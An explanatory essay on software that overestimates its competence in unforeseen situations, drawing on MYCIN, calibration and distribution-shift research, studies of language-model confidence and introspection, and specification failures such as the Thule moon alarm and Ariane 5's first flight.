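# Programs that overestimate their competence in unforeseen situations

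## What a program is built for and what it meets in use

Programmers build a program for a limited range of situations, and people then use it in others. Sometimes the program stops or reports an error. Often it produces an answer that looks like its correct answers, so nobody has a reason to doubt it. Such failures occur in conventional software, rule-based medical programs, image classifiers, language models and driverless cars.

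The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) gave an early example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, where he described the program MYCIN as "not knowing its limitations". Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends only two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

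The antibiotic is a reasonable choice, but MYCIN left out fluids, which are the most urgent treatment. According to the World Health Organization's *Cholera* (2026), patients with severe cholera need intravenous fluids, oral rehydration solution and antibiotics. Without treatment the disease can kill within hours, but treatment centres should be able to keep deaths below 1% of cases.

McCarthy also described the program's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. MYCIN's ontology contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It did not include illness or death, so the program could hold no information about either. In the section *Common Sense Knowledge*, he added that MYCIN makes no prognosis. Its rules turn the user's answers into a treatment without working out what happens to the patient while the drug acts. The physicians who supplied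 the rules had considered the treatments' effects, so MYCIN could do without a prognosis within its narrow domain. He used cholera to illustrate the harder problem of simultaneous events. While the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, the patient is losing fluids, and that loss is likely to be fatal.

MYCIN is an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to problems in one field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the designers' book on the project, divides such a system into a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base consists mostly of rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C", and the inference engine applies them. MYCIN's engine mainly worked backward from a goal, such as finding the organism responsible. It looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal and asked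 the user for the facts those rules required. The closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, puts the knowledge base at 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts, with a list of 120 organisms.

MYCIN could reject a word it did not recognize and still accept an impossible or dangerous combination of words it did. Medicine came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after the MYCIN team had finished its work, and MYCIN answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response", as McCarthy noted. This crude check stops the consultation from going wrong unnoticed. McCarthy also mischievously told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid. MYCIN accepted this, although, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, it had a rule concluding that male patients are not pregnant.

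The makers of a trained model collect examples instead of writing rules. Each example often comes with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match those answers well. The model may then depend on patterns that nobody chose. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies models that rely on features such as an image's background, which can correlate with the right label only in the training data.

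### Terms for the gap

*Competence* here means how often a system does its task correctly, and any figure for it should state the range of situations it covers. The best evidence on MYCIN comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), in which MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several other prescribers each prescribed treatment for the same ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. This is a good result, although ten cases is a small sample, as the evaluators admitted. The raters often disagreed with one another, so the remaining 35% are not all plain errors. Because all ten patients had meningitis, the study gives no information about how MYCIN performs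 on other diseases, such as cholera.

A system's *design range* is the set of situations its makers specified, built or trained it to handle. MYCIN's rules show much of its design range. Training examples largely determine a trained model's design range, and there may be no list of what those examples include.

An *unforeseen situation* is one that arises in use and that the designers neither provided for nor deliberately excluded. Legionnaires' disease is an example. Cholera is a less clear example, because a program for blood infections and meningitis implicitly excludes intestinal diseases, yet the program accepted a cholera case as input.

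*Coverage* is the share of situations met in use that fall inside the design range. It depends as much on where people use the program as on the program itself. MYCIN would have had high coverage on a ward of meningitis patients and lower coverage in a clinic that also treated cholera.

For trained models, researchers usually describe the same gap in statistical terms. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. How different the source must be is partly a matter of judgement. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes OOD test sets as samples from "meaningfully different distributions", and people can disagree about which differences are meaningful.

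An out-of-distribution input need not lead to a wrong answer. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes fifty models trained to classify radar images, four of which were studied closely. The distance of each test image from a reference set of 10,000 images was measured in the model's internal representation. By that measure, between about 45% and 94% of the images in one test set counted as outliers, depending on the model and the settings, but the models on average classified that set very well. An evaluation therefore has to measure both how unfamiliar the inputs are and how often the model gets them wrong.

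A program that is more accurate than another on familiar data may be less accurate on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports on many models trained on images of coloured digits, some of which were deliberately mislabelled. When few labels were wrong, the models that did better on the training distribution also did better on the shifted test set. When many were wrong, the models that did better on the training distribution did worse on the shifted set. This reversal also depended on the models fitting the wrong labels, and it disappeared when training was stopped early. It is therefore probably not the usual case, but it shows that accuracy on familiar data is not enough to infer accuracy on shifted data.

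*Confidence* is a number that a system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. *Calibration* is agreement between that number and how often the answers are actually right. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

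Calibration, like competence, holds for a given range of situations. *ODP-Bench* (2025) plots accuracy against confidence for image classifiers on the standard ImageNet collection and on two out-of-distribution (OOD) collections. On both OOD collections, the curves depart from the ideal line, where accuracy equals confidence, and the calibration error is much larger than on ImageNet.

### Four separate judgements

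When people say that a program "overestimated itself", they may be mixing up four things: how competent the program is, how competent its outputs imply it is, how competent its designers believe it is, and how competent its users believe it is. These can all differ, as they did with MYCIN.

Its actual competence was high for meningitis and evidently poor for cholera.

The system's *self-estimate*, if it has one, is a state or output that stands for its own chance of being right. MYCIN did produce numbers, called certainty factors, and it would be natural to take them for a self-estimate. *Major Lessons from This Work* warns against reading them as probabilities. If they were probabilistic, the factor on a rule with supporting evidence *e* for a conclusion *h* would be approximately

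$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and $P(h \mid e)$ the probability after it. A factor of 0.5 could then mean a rise from 20% to 60%, or equally a rise from 80% to 90%. It measures how much the evidence added, which is different from the chance that the conclusion is true. The designers later decided that the factors also included the risk of leaving an organism untreated, and that "importance" was a better name for what they measured. None of these numbers stood for the chance that the patient would recover. That makes it doubtful whether MYCIN itself overestimated anything, a question that the next section takes up.

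MYCIN's designers were fairly modest about what it could do. They wrote that their formalism "loses strength when it is stretched outside the limits of its design". They had originally meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They also assumed a cooperative user who knew medicine.

Users' beliefs are harder to establish, since MYCIN never went into routine use. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors on cassettes. Some thought so, if somebody kept the database current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable, because it contained no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the experts disagreed partly about doctors, since a physician who understands the documentation will know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. In a 1983 draft, *What is common sense and what programs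 need it*, he wrote more generally that until programs have some common sense, a person has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

For any of the three estimates, *overestimation* is the estimated success rate minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive.

### How an average hides the failure

Take a system that is right 99% of the time inside its design range and 40% of the time outside it. Write $c$ for coverage. Overall accuracy is then

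$$0.99\,c + 0.40\,(1 - c)$$

The system is right 96.05% of the time overall if 5% of cases fall outside the range, and 87.2% of the time if 20% do. Suppose the designer believes it is right 99% of the time both inside and outside the range.

| Cases outside the design range | Overall accuracy | Designer's overestimate, all cases | Designer's overestimate, cases outside | Wrong answers per 10,000 cases: inside / outside |
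|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.05% | 2.95 points | 59 points | 95 / 300 |
| 20% | 87.2% | 11.8 points | 59 points | 80 / 1,200 |

In the 5% case the designer is wrong by about 3 points on average, which many people would ignore, but by 59 points for a person whose case falls outside the range. About three quarters of the errors (300 of 395) come from 5% of the cases.

Users also can't tell from the average accuracy which situation they are in, though different situations call for quite different precautions. This system is about 96% accurate overall when 5% of cases fall outside what it was built for. The overall figure would be about the same if only 3% of cases fell outside and the system got all of them wrong, or if it had no weak region and was right 96% of the time on every kind of case.

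Having a system report its confidence doesn't help by itself. Suppose a system is right in 99% of cases inside its range and 40% of cases outside it, and reports 96.05% confidence in every answer. If 5% of cases fall outside the range, the system is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is about 56 points too high for those cases and about 3 points too low for the rest. If the share outside rises to 20%, the same confidence is almost 9 points too high overall. To be useful in individual cases, the system would have to report about 99% inside the range and about 40% outside it, which requires some way of telling the two apart.

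A real program's competence also varies within the range it was designed for. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a fake-news detector averages 88.65% on a collection of Chinese social-media posts, but scores 97.37% on military subjects and 75.00% on science. Two other detectors have nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their lowest subject scores differ by 2.7 points, which someone comparing only the averages would miss.

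Performance can drop more on unfamiliar sources than a headline figure suggests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports tests of classifiers trained to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious example above a random harmless one. One classifier reached 0.997 on fresh data from the sources used in training, but only 0.912 on sources held out of training entirely. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore rose from 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. The loss on the harder sources was larger than the average gap suggests, because the average includes several easy, harmless sources on which the classifier was nearly perfect whether or not it had trained on them.

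Researchers in medical imaging call this pattern *hidden stratification*, a term that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A model with excellent overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare but aggressive type of cancer. The usual remedy is to split the test set into groups and report the worst group's result beside the average. This works only for groups that someone has thought to separate. MYCIN's designers, for example, could not have set aside a group of Legionnaires' cases before anyone understood the disease.

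## Whether the overestimate belongs to the program or to its designers

It is natural to say that MYCIN thought it could treat the patient with cholera. Whether this is literally true depends on what it takes for a program to think.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed two criteria for statements that ascribe beliefs to machines. Such a statement is *legitimate* when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

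His simplest example was a thermostat. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considered this legitimate but admitted it was hardly useful, since people understand thermostats perfectly well without it. He gave the thermostat no beliefs about its own beliefs, such as a belief that it believes the room is too hot. He added that the machines people had built so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs, and that programs would need them to reason about what they don't know and where to find it. A self-estimate is one of these rarer beliefs, because it is about the system's own answers rather than the room or the patient.

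The heating system in McCarthy's house is an example of a system with no such state. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether a thermostat there mistakenly believed that the room was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had failed to shut off the hot water because a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed. A more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, and would report failures and adapt to them. His system did not overestimate its control over the water, because it had no state representing that control.

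McCarthy also wanted to ascribe as few beliefs as possible. If two sets of beliefs explained a machine's behaviour equally well, he preferred the smaller one, which is why he ascribed none to stones. This counts against saying that MYCIN believed it could treat cholera. The belief explains nothing, because MYCIN would have recommended the same tetracycline without it. MYCIN did check whether it had some piece of information and ask for it if not, which McCarthy counted as a simple form of introspection, but this is different from estimating its chance of success.

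The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar approach in 1971, which he called the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on that basis. Against a chess computer, this is usually much easier than tracing the program (the design stance) or the electronics (the physical stance). McCarthy found Dennett's views very similar to his own, but thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much. In McCarthy's view, their beliefs were almost always about particular positions rather than chess in general, and this accounted for many of their weaknesses.

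The same caution applies to a program's estimates of its own competence. A chess program can rate a position as good for White without having any information about how reliable its ratings are in positions of that type. The intentional stance is especially likely to mislead in unforeseen situations, because people who adopt it attribute to the program the beliefs that a rational agent would have. They might wrongly assume, for example, that MYCIN had some idea of whether it could treat cholera, because a sensible doctor would.

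### Three cases and a test

Suppose a bank uses software to read handwritten amounts on cheques. In the simplest version, the software reads the amount and the bank pays it. A second version also computes a confidence score and stores it in a file that nobody opens. A third version sends the cheque to a clerk whenever the score is below 0.90. All three are given a cheque in a style of handwriting that nobody foresaw, on which the software is right only half the time. All three read 1,000 as 7,000, and the second and third versions give that reading a score of 0.95.

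The version with no score doesn't estimate its own competence, so only people overestimated it. The version that stores its score contains an overestimate of 45 points, but this did not affect the payment. In the version that sends low scores to a clerk, the overestimate is part of the reason the bank paid, since a score of 0.50 would have stopped the payment.

To tell the last two versions apart, lower the estimate, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. Write the system's action as

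$$a = g(e, s)$$

where $e$ is the estimate and $s$ is everything else, including the image, the amount the software read and the bank's rules. Changing $e$ from 0.95 to 0.50 makes no difference if the software only stores the score, but it stops the payment if low scores go to a clerk. The change has to be large enough. Going from 0.95 to 0.92 changes nothing in either version, because both numbers are above the threshold. The test should also include what people do with the score. If somebody did open the file every evening and recall doubtful payments, the score would affect the outcome through that person.

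The logic of this test comes from McCarthy's paper. He called an action free if changing the machine's belief "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. This requires changing one belief while leaving the rest alone, and he used a small function to show why that is harder than it sounds. Let $u = f(x, y, z)$, with $f(1,1,1) = 3$ and $f(2,1,1) = 5$. When all three quantities are 1, it is true within this theory that $u$ would be 5 if $x$ were 2. Someone could object that, in the real world, changing $x$ would also have changed $y$, so $u$ might not be 5. The reliability of the answer therefore depends on how well the theory divides the system into $x$, $y$ and $z$.

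The programmers of the cheque software stored its score in a separate variable, which anyone with access can overwrite. Nobody has separated out the estimate in a neural network, so a researcher has to find it among a very large number of internal values and can't be sure of changing nothing else.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. The model answered factual questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. The researchers picked 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The difference between the groups' average activations gave the researchers a direction for "more confident".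 They then shifted the model's activations along or against that direction on 500 other questions.

The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. Between these two settings, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated that about 67% of the effect came through the change in confidence and about 26% through a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention. The 67% is less informative than it looks, because the confidence shift they measured is very close to a measure of abstention itself. It is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability, and the model always chooses the most probable option.

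Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They first measured the confidence of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without an option to abstain, then added the option. An extra 0.1 of confidence in the first round went with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining in the second, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty. This is only a correlation, but the first measurement could not have reflected a preference for the abstain option. Together, the two experiments make it likely that these models have an estimate that helps determine whether they answer. Models' choices of which tasks to take on also tend to follow their own estimates of success, as a later section describes.

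### Monitoring and control

Psychologists make a similar distinction about people. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental processes into an *object level*, which does the learning and remembering, and a *meta-level* above it. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and *control* is the meta-level's influence on the object level. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, the meta-level contains a model of the object level and uses it to send new commands. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) describes how people observe themselves as they learn, remember and solve problems, and regulate their thoughts and actions accordingly. For example, a student may judge that she doesn't know a chapter well enough and go back to it.

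The cheque software that records its confidence score but does not use it has monitoring without control. Software that refers doubtful cheques to a clerk has both, and either can fail. A score of 0.95 on handwriting that the software reads correctly half the time is a monitoring fault. If the score is a correct 0.50 but the software refers only cheques scoring below 0.40, the fault is in the control. The two faults need different repairs, and improving a score that nothing uses will not prevent wrong payments.

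People also misjudge their own thinking, often because they rely on indirect signs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of fluency, the ease with which someone processes information. Fluency often accompanies accurate memory, but when people reason in a hurry, they overlook things that matter, and the ease of their answers creates an illusion that the answers are right. A person's confidence can therefore be unreliable and still belong to that person.

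### Whether this shifts the blame

One objection to saying that a program overestimated itself is that this excuses the people responsible. A bank that has paid out 7,000 instead of 1,000 would presumably rather blame overconfident software than its own decision to rely on it.

But the statement only places the cause of the error in a particular part of the program. It leaves open who is responsible for the error. McCarthy thought that whether an action was free could be a technical matter within a given theory of a machine's beliefs, and he treated praise and blame as a separate problem. Judging a machine morally would require a theory with at least one moral axiom and a machine with beliefs about the welfare of others. No machine of the time had such beliefs, and he doubted that anyone should build machines open to moral judgement even if it became possible.

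Ascribing a false belief to a program can lead back to its designers. One of McCarthy's reasons for such ascriptions was that they help with debugging. A programmer identifies the false belief, then looks at just enough of the code to see how the program represents it and what caused it. In the cheque example, the programmer would find that people chose the handwriting samples, set the threshold at 0.90, decided that a high score was enough to pay without a person looking, and decided how much to test the score on unfamiliar handwriting. The version with no score has fewer such decisions to examine.

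The objection has some merit when applied to public statements. A reader told that "the system was overconfident" may take this as a complete explanation and not ask who set the threshold.

### Whether a model's self-report is about the model

Another objection applies only to language models. The text they learn from includes a lot about AI assistants. A model's prediction of its own behaviour may just repeat claims from that text about assistants in general, in which case "self-estimate" would be the wrong name for it.

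Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models from six laboratories, including three frontier models run both with and without reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behaviour. In one, the model answers exam questions and the user then insists that a different answer is right. For each exam subject, the researchers recorded how often each model gave up a correct answer and asked the model to predict that rate. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

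They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model had special knowledge of itself, its predictions should have been worse when the questions were no longer about it.

| What the models saw | Question about the model itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, all models | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| Exact test questions, all models | +0.24 | +0.28 |
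| Exact test questions, frontier models only | +0.27 | +0.26 |

The last row is a simple average of the published figures for the three frontier models, with and without reasoning. These models' predictions were no less accurate when the question didn't refer to the model itself. Their predictions also matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own. Across all models, the average of the *other* models' predictions about themselves was more accurate (+0.35) than the model's own prediction. Models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better after reading a record of their past behaviour, but they predicted another model just as well from that model's record.

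Mentioning the self did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Exam accuracy is the evaluation closest to competence in the sense used here. Models that saw the exact questions predicted an accuracy 7 points too high when the question was about themselves, and 5 points too high when it was about AI agents in general. Most of that overestimate, then, had little to do with the self. (With only a description of the task, both predictions were too low.)

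These results are weaker evidence about competence than about behaviour in general. Models largely struggle with the same exam subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add very little. On tasks where a model acts as an agent over many steps, up to about 97% was specific to the model, but the models saw only the opening of each task, and even good self-knowledge might not let them forecast a long interaction. The clearest evidence comes from evaluations between these two extremes, such as the one with the insistent user. The experiments also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its own tendencies from one that misreports them.

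Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found some evidence on the other side. He recorded a model's activations in response to a request about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave him a pattern representing the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output.

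Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. The production models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer yes does not explain the detections. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then mentioned the ocean.

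There is some dispute about how significant this is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication in open models by Lederman and Mahowald, who examined whether a model might only be noticing that its input text looks unusual given the injection. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, using a small amount of extra training. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds only "quasi-introspection", although it applies a very demanding standard that requires a system to be able to simulate its own operation.

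The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different things. Lindsey requires that a self-report depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. An injected concept is present in the activations while the model is answering, so a report can depend on it. The rate at which a model gives up correct answers in law is not present in the same way. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate exists only in how the model's weights handle many separate questions, and that no single pass through the network represents it. If so, introspection is more plausible for a model's confidence in one particular answer, which Kumaran and colleagues manipulated, than for its forecast of its performance on a whole class of tasks.

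Forecasts that do come from general knowledge can still count as self-estimates by the test above. If a lower forecast would have led the model to decline a task, the forecast is part of the reason it went ahead, wherever it came from. People make such estimates too. A surgeon who has performed an operation only twice might take the national success rate as her own chance of success. The estimate is about her, and she may well use it to decide whether to operate, so if it is too high, she has overestimated herself.

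She has not monitored her own performance, so her estimate would stay the same if her hands began to shake. Likewise, a forecast based on what a model has learned about AI assistants might not change if an update damaged the model's arithmetic. One could check this by reversing the earlier test, lowering the model's competence while keeping the question fixed, to see whether the estimate falls. If it does not, the estimate will be accurate only as long as the model resembles the assistants it has learned about. The resemblance is close on exam subjects, where a given model's accuracy correlated at +0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up records of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection, although it might have no relevant record in an unforeseen situation.

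## How unstated assumptions get into a specification

Records of past cases are little help with a case unlike any of them, and designers have the same difficulty when they write a *specification*, a description of how a program should behave. They can include only the conditions that occur to them. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a specification always leaves something out, and that a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification does not reveal what is missing.

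### From the model to the world

Designers start from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world the program deals with. For a program that sets drug doses, they might assume that patients absorb the drug at a rate proportional to their weight. Designers of automatic traffic lights assume that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road and can cross the junction within a certain time. Smith noted that bicycles often contain too little metal. He once saw a tractor still halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got a green light.

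Every model has to leave things out. The dosing program ignores the patients' taste in music, and a program that tried to account for everything about them would never produce a dose. Even careful designers therefore have to choose what to omit before they know which omissions will matter.

A program acts on the real world, including the parts that its model omits. A drug, for example, may go into a patient with a kidney disease that the designers never considered. Acting can also reveal that the model is wrong. An industrial robot can use force sensors to check whether its claw has closed on the wheel it was meant to pick up. But learning this way requires the right sensors, a way to revise the model, and mistakes small enough to recover from.

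A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. People write both in terms of the same model, so the proof can show that they are consistent with each other but not that either fits the world. If the specification of the dosing program omits kidney disease, the program can satisfy it and still poison the patient. Smith thought computer scientists should call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

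His example is a program that factors a number. The specification is to take a number $C$ and produce numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works, and proves that it meets the specification. She then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but she forgot to specify that the factors must be other than 1 and the number itself.

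Repairing the specification is harder than it looks. Smith's second version still allows an unwanted answer, and a third version, added in this report, has a different fault.

| What the specification requires | An answer it allows for 14 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| $A \times B = C$ | 1 and 14 | Neither number should be 1 |
| The same, with $A \neq 1$ and $B \neq 1$ | −1 and −14 | Both numbers should be positive |
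| The same, with $A$ and $B$ whole numbers above 1 | 2 and 7 | What to do with 13, which has no such factors |

With the third version, a program that keeps trying pairs until one works could run forever on 13. The programmer can find all this out by trying a few numbers, because she can recognize a good answer, but most specifications concern things that are harder to check than multiplication.

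### The moon over Thule

Smith's main example of a model that left out something important is a false alarm at Thule, in Greenland. The United States had just built the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System there, with radars facing the Arctic to detect Soviet missiles. On 5 October 1960, the station indicated that a large group of missiles was approaching. In Smith's account, an informal conference doubted the warning because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radars had in fact picked up echoes from the rising moon.

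Smith took the story from a 1972 book that cited newspaper reports from December 1960. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the US Air Defense Command, confirms the date and the cause. The moon set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, at the command centre in Colorado. But Ray gives a different reason for the calm response. The system should have gone on to predict where the missiles would land, and when it didn't, the staff treated the alarm as false. Ray doesn't mention Khrushchev or a conference.

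Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. Ray's study contains none of this, but a military command has some reason to make an embarrassing alarm sound routine, and a magazine has some reason to make it sound dramatic. The National Security Archive also attributes the false warning to echoes from the moon, so the cause is well supported, but it is doubtful that political common sense prevented a disaster.

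The moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away, and the radar had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, so the equipment probably miscalculated the moon's distance. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about 0.03 seconds from 2,500 nautical miles away and about 2.6 seconds from the moon. By the time the moon's echo returns, the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the equipment matches the echo to one of those later pulses, the moon appears to be within range. The assumption that every echo belongs to a recent pulse is harmless as long as nothing distant reflects strongly enough to be detected.

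According to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement for the system included rejecting false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent a false alarm caused by the moon. Thule also still lacked its tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms, because the first-phase budget didn't cover one.

Engineers soon found a permanent way to keep moon echoes out of the computer. Then vehicles driving near the radar reflectors caused false alarms, as did signal generators used for maintenance. After that, satellites and their fragments caused more false alarms until another modification in July 1961. Each repair dealt with one unstated condition, and the engineers learned about the next one from another false alarm.

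### Conditions that cannot all be listed

McCarthy called this difficulty the *qualification problem*. No one can write down all the conditions under which an action works. His example, from 1980, was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

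Smith made a similar point with a hypothetical contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use no more than 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. The people involved also have expectations they would hardly think of writing down, and they rely on common sense to fill these gaps. The buyer expects the refrigerator not to weigh more than a ton or hurl objects across the room when someone opens the door. The supplier expects that nobody will run it upside down, put a working toaster inside or unplug it and then complain about the temperature.

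McCarthy's proposal for giving programs something similar was a form of *default reasoning*, in which a system draws the usual conclusion unless it has information against it. In simplified form, the rule for the boat is

$$\text{boat}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \text{usable}(x)$$

That is, if $x$ is a boat and nothing is abnormal about it, $x$ is usable. The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as its information allows, a step McCarthy called *circumscription*. If it knows only that there is a boat, it concludes that the boat is usable. If it then learns that an oar is broken, and has a rule that a boat with a broken oar is abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

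This means nobody has to check every condition before acting, and designers can add exceptions one at a time without rewriting the main rule. This approach would have made the repairs at Thule tidier. The original rule could have been that an object crossing the radar beams is a missile unless something is abnormal, and the engineers could then have added that the moon crossing the beams is abnormal.

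Before they added it, though, the program would have concluded that the moon was a missile. Default reasoning can use an exception only if the program can represent it and has a rule connecting it to the conclusion. MYCIN had no variable for death, so a patient's dying could not have made it withdraw a default. The program also reaches the same conclusion whether it has checked for a problem and found none or has no way to check. For example, it would conclude "usable" both for a boat that somebody inspected this morning and for one about which the program has no information.

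McCarthy presented circumscription as a rule for making conjectures, which can be wrong. How often they are right depends on where people use the program. Assuming that a boat is sound works well at a boat-hire business but badly on a beach full of abandoned boats, even though the logic is the same.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

Designers can also overlook a condition they have already considered if it no longer holds. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

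The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, produces meaningful results only while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers let it continue for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if they stopped the countdown in its last few seconds, they could restart without a normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and did not require the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably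 because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The alignment software calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. A 16-bit signed integer can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, and a value outside that range caused an error.

The designers had analysed the code and found seven variables at risk of such errors. But they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The source code did not refer to any justification for the decision, and the project had so much documentation that outside reviewers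 were unlikely to find the assumption.

The assumption held on Ariane 4 because that rocket could not go fast enough horizontally in the first 40 seconds of flight to bring the horizontal bias near the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the bias reached 10,000 on Ariane 4. The limit is more than three times that, which looks like a comfortable margin. But if the bias grows in proportion to velocity, it reaches 50,000 on Ariane 5 and exceeds the limit.

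The error occurred 36.7 seconds after ignition, about ten seconds before the alignment software would have switched itself off. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It also treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data, and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

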